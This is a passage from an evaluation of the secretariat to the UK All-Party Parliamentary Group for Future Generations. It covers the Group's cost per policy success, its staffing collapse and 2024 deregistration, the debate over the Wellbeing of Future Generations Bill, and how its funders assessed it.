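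### The cost of each success

The Group cost about £34,000 per success if it deserves full credit for all three. Hilton's more cautious 2025 attribution shares add up to 0.95 of a policy change (0.50 for the risk review and Lords committee together, and 0.45 for Scotland). Dividing the Group's £101,500 by 0.95 gives about £107,000 per fully attributed success.

Much of the difference comes from counting the Lords committee and the risk review as one success. If each counted separately, with a 50% share, the cost would be about £70,000. Dividing by the counterfactual figures instead gives about £63,000 for each change that would not otherwise have happened, but those figures are less reliable.

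The £107,000 excludes the pay that Hilton and Baylon gave up in the first period, which would bring the total to about £151,000. It also excludes spending after June 2021, although the attribution shares cover work done up to 2025, including any by the Group itself. But the calculation also assigns the cost of every event and unsuccessful campaign to the successes, as if the Group had produced nothing else of value. Staff spent only about an eighth of their time in the second period on the risk paper, equivalent to roughly £8,000 of that period's spending.

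More importantly, the calculation leaves out how much each success was worth. It counts better risk assessment and an unfulfilled Scottish promise equally, although Hilton rated the first medium and the second low. If the Scottish promise is worth nothing until somebody acts on it, the whole £101,500 bought half the credit for one medium-sized improvement, which is equivalent to about £203,000 for full credit. Even that could be good value if the improvement made a national disaster slightly less likely or less deadly, but neither Sempere nor the Group tried to estimate whether it did.

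## Capacity, risks and the group's history after 2021

Sempere thought the Group's main value lay in preparing for policies that nobody had yet worked out, so a low price per policy change would not have decided his evaluation. He saw no ambitious "longtermist policy agenda" that it could simply promote. The Group could campaign for a Future Generations Bill, nudge other laws in a longtermist direction or help the government prepare for another pandemic, but he considered these proposals small compared with what such an agenda might contain.

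Contacts in Parliament take years to build, so Sempere valued the Group's head start of more than two years. The Group could also help people working on an agenda choose between ideas by telling them which had a chance politically. He therefore thought it sensible for the Group to establish itself in Parliament first and look for bigger proposals in the meantime.

The Group had had paid staff for about two years when Sempere wrote. To count this as a head start, he had to assume that the Group would still exist when somebody had an agenda, and that its staff would want to work on it.

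Sempere weighed three risks against the benefit. The best known among effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, was "poisoning the well". Politicians who first encountered longtermist ideas in a poor form might be less willing to consider them later. Sempere thought this was unlikely and that building capacity early was worth some risk of it.

Sempere also worried that the Group's leaders might be good lobbyists and researchers but unable to run a lobbying organisation of, say, 20 people, and that replacing them would be awkward by the time this became clear. This would matter only if the Group grew substantially.

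Sempere was more concerned that the Group might discourage a more capable founder from starting a better organisation, because somebody was already doing the work. He thought this might have happened with the Iodine Global Network, which works against iodine deficiency. It may have been too weak to build strong national groups, yet large enough to make setting up a rival awkward. But he believed effective altruism had too few people with policy expertise, rather than so many that they got in each other's way. He gave no probabilities for any of these risks.

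### Staffing and closure

The Group had already begun to lose capacity when Sempere wrote. Hilton had tried and failed to raise money to expand, mostly for policy research. He took another job in early 2021 and stayed on for one day a week to manage Brian, whom he describes as junior. The table gives his later account of the staffing.

| Period | Full-time posts | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 to January 2021 | 1, rising to 2 in spring 2020 | Risk paper, inquiry, UK bill |
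| February 2021 to March 2022 | 1.4 | UK bill, checking new bills for long-term effects |
| April to October 2022 | 0.3 | Foresight paper for the UN Development Programme |
| About November 2022 to January 2024 | 1 | Ukraine, scenario planning |
| Early 2024 to October 2025 | 0 | None |

Brian resigned in March 2022, and Baylon left her other job later that year to run the secretariat full time. Her background was in defence and foresight (the study of possible futures as a guide to planning), and the Group's work shifted toward those subjects. Its main product in 2023 was a set of scenarios for Ukraine in 2040. According to the Group's website, these were developed through six months of workshops with dozens of experts, and the Ukrainian Parliament planned to test some of its policies against them.

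In May 2022, members of the Ukrainian Parliament formed a cross-party group on strategic foresight, similar to the APPG. Giving What We Can's *Secretariat to the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* credits scenario exercises run by the APPG with contributing to this. This is the closest match to the step Sempere added to the theory of change, in which success in Britain prompts changes elsewhere in Europe, although the Ukrainians copied a type of parliamentary group rather than a policy. Hilton lists the Ukrainian group as a key impact, but he did not work on it and gave it no scores.

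Some of the funders had probably not expected this work. Hilton wrote in 2025 that the change of staff had greatly affected the choice of topics. He thought effective altruist funders may for a time have paid for work that did not closely match their interests, and that he could have warned them more clearly. Sempere had described the Group's capacity as something that any longtermist with good proposals could use later, but much of it depended on particular people, who took their knowledge and interests with them when they left.

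In early 2024 Baylon had to stop work, and the Group did not have a steady enough income to hire cover. With no secretariat, it lost its registration in March. Baylon began to revive it in mid-2025, and by November it was back on the register, had new officers and was running events. It held a joint event with the Ukrainian group in December. Hilton's account ends there, and it is unclear how active the Group has been in 2026.

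The gap came at a bad time, because the Group had hoped to get its inquiry's recommendations into party manifestos before the 2024 general election, according to Founders Pledge. When the election was held in July, the Group had no staff and had not published the inquiry. Hilton wrote in December 2025 that the near-final draft had become dated and needed rewriting, which Baylon planned to do within a few months. The Group also lost its contacts with any MPs who were defeated or stood down at the election. Peers such as Rees and Bird were unaffected, so the Group did not have to start from nothing, but it had lost much of the head start Sempere had counted on in 2021.

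Sempere did not list dependence on one person as a risk. The Group cost so little because its staff was tiny, but this also meant that a single absence could close it. His support for another hire was better judged than his list of risks, since a second experienced employee could have kept the Group on the register in 2024.

### The UK bill

The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill was the closest the Group came to an ambitious agenda in 2021. Lord Bird led the campaign for it with staff from *The Big Issue*, the magazine he co-founded. Brian and Hilton estimated that the secretariat spent a quarter of its staff time on the Bill between June 2020 and June 2021, twice what it spent on the risk paper, although this probably included the campaign in Scotland.

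The bill's long title, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2021-22*, sets out its main provisions. The government would consult the public on national wellbeing goals. Public bodies would have to set objectives, assess how their decisions affected future generations, and account for their spending on prevention. One minister in each department would have a duty to promote the interests of future generations, and a new commission would do so for the whole country. The government would also have to publish a report on trends and risks for at least the next 25 years.

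Ministers had declined to support an earlier draft of the bill in March 2020. The secretariat then helped Bird's team make the bill more attractive to Conservatives, and introduced the campaign to Simon Fell, a Conservative MP who took up a version in the Commons. The Lords debated Bird's version on 25 June 2021, the day after Sempere published his post. Only three peers spoke against it, according to Brian and Hilton. Baroness Watkins backed the principles but questioned whether so much detail could constrain governments, as Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Debate* (2021) records.

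The bill did not become law. It returned in the next session, as Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2022-23* shows, and failed again. By October 2021 Brian and Hilton were already suggesting that the Group spend less time on the bill in its current form and look for smaller changes in the same direction.

In March 2022 Larks and Myers (2022) criticised the bill in detail in *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They shared its aims but thought it could harm future generations if passed as drafted. Public bodies would have to meet present needs "without compromising" the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Read strictly, this could rule out a project that brought large benefits now but did slight harm later. Larks and Myers feared that opponents of new infrastructure would use such duties to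 block it. They blamed the similar Welsh law for the cancellation of a road whose expected benefits were 2.2 times its costs. They also objected that the bill's operative clauses never mentioned existential risks.

Hilton replied in a comment that the bill was a campaigning tool and would never pass in that form. Bird's staff had adapted the Welsh law without professional drafters. They had included as many ideas as possible because politicians like to support bills that contain their own. Hilton agreed that the courts should not have the final say and that five separate forms of oversight were too many. He defended the wording on risk, his main contribution to the draft, saying that CSER staff had advised him to write "global risks" instead of "existential risks". He still thought the bill would do more good than harm if it passed.

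Myers answered that a campaigning tool can also do damage if it builds support for the wrong measures. He leaned towards thinking it would have been better to have no bill at all, though he was less sure of this than of his objections to its text.

Myers and Hilton disagreed mainly over whether governments should do more long-term planning at all. Myers thought British governments had often done it badly, for example by trying since the 1930s to move jobs away from the most productive parts of the country. He preferred separate reforms for separate problems, and suggested testing any general duty on a random selection of mayors first. Hilton replied that planning had gone well in several areas, including flood defence, sewers and financial stability. He wanted strong evidence before leaving political short-termism alone.

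Neither list is conclusive, because each man chose his own examples. Hilton later moved somewhat closer to his critics' view, writing in 2025 that he leaned more towards specific policies than before and that work on particular risks might have achieved more.

The exchange supports Sempere's view that longtermists did not have a well-developed agenda. Hilton admitted that nobody had publicly set out the bill's theory of change before his comment, although the Group had been campaigning for a bill since before May 2020. He also wrote that nobody knew with any certainty how to fix short-termism.

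However, both sides liked a more specific set of proposals in *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks that CLTR published in June 2021. The proposals included a government Chief Risk Officer. Hilton had written the relevant section, and the Group held a launch for parliamentarians. So a partial agenda appeared in the same month as Sempere's post, and Hilton's experience in the Group probably helped to shape it. This is good evidence that the Group's capacity was useful. But CLTR did much of the later campaigning, so the proposals did not depend on the Group's survival.

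### The three risks in practice

Larks and Myers also raised a version of Sempere's first risk. They knew people in government who were sympathetic to effective altruism and might think less of it for backing a poor bill. Many outsiders they spoke to believed effective altruists were behind the bill. Hilton replied that the movement did not lead the campaign, and that he knew of only one tweet attacking the movement over the bill. Haydn Belfield, who worked at CSER, estimated that three or four of about 100 supporting organisations could count as effective altruist. Another commenter, Nathan Young, thought a clearer public statement of this would have avoided "a lot of blowback", which suggests there was more criticism than Hilton had seen.

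None of them identified a politician or official who had become less willing to listen. That fits Sempere's low estimate of the risk, although people who lose interest in an idea rarely say so. The government accepted many of the Lords risk committee's recommendations that month, so it was still engaging with the subject despite any damage from the bill.

Brian and Hilton had also worried that other campaigners might attach the phrase "future generations" to policies the Group disliked, or that one party might claim the cause and drive the others away. Larks and Myers thought the bill already looked partisan because the Conservative government opposed it. Belfield pointed out that governments of every party routinely oppose bills of this kind. Larks and Myers said some supporters had put their hopes in a Labour government. When Labour won in July 2024, the Group had been off the register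 for four months.

The secretariat never grew beyond the equivalent of two full-time posts, so the risk of promoting leaders beyond their ability did not arise. Its main difficulty was keeping even one full-time post.

CLTR's growth is some evidence against the risk that the Group crowded out a better organisation. CLTR grew alongside the Group, which gave it advice and research. In the first half of 2021, CLTR was due to receive $1,013,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). That was almost six times as much as the Group was due to receive in the same round. The Group had clearly not deterred CLTR's founders or its largest donors. However, CLTR did not run a parliamentary group, so the Group could still have deterred somebody who would have run a better one. Such a person had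 about 20 months to step in while the Group was off the register, and Hilton mentions nobody who did.

### Other funders and evaluators

Several funders had backed the Group before Sempere reviewed it. In November 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to longtermist projects, gave Hilton $62,000 for the secretariat. In a two-sentence explanation, Oliver Habryka (2019) wrote that the Group seemed to have "found significant traction" and that many members of Parliament had found its work valuable, but he gave no examples and mentioned no risks. He noted that the fund had lacked the time to explain its grants in as much detail as usual.

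Tallinn was the Group's largest known donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists $80,000 from him, and the 2021 announcement lists another $171,000.

In each Survival and Flourishing Fund round, six advisers estimated the value of giving more money to each applicant, and the funders decided how much weight to give each adviser. The system favours applicants that at least one adviser is excited about, so an applicant could get a grant without impressing most of them. Habryka was an adviser in both rounds, so the three grants were not independent judgements.

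The $171,000 was worth about £120,000, enough to cover roughly two years of the Group's spending at its 2020–21 rate. The money probably came too late to keep Hilton, who might have left for his other job anyway.

Founders Pledge's later recommendation is undated, but it links to the Ukraine scenarios of June 2023 and refers to the 2024 election as upcoming, so it was probably written when Baylon was the only employee, perhaps within months of the closure. Founders Pledge put more weight than Sempere on the policy changes the Group claimed, and agreed with him that the Group could usefully grow. It listed plans for research on AI and other emerging technologies, and for a similar group in the European Parliament. It did not discuss any risks, including the Group's dependence on one person.

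Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, recommended the Group because Founders Pledge did. It dropped the recommendation when it changed which evaluators it relied on, so neither decision reflected a separate assessment of the Group.

There is no sign that Sempere's review changed any of these decisions. The two 2019 grants came well before it, and he published it only six days before the end of the half-year in which the 2021 round took place. Founders Pledge and Giving What We Can could have read it, but neither mentions it among its reasons.
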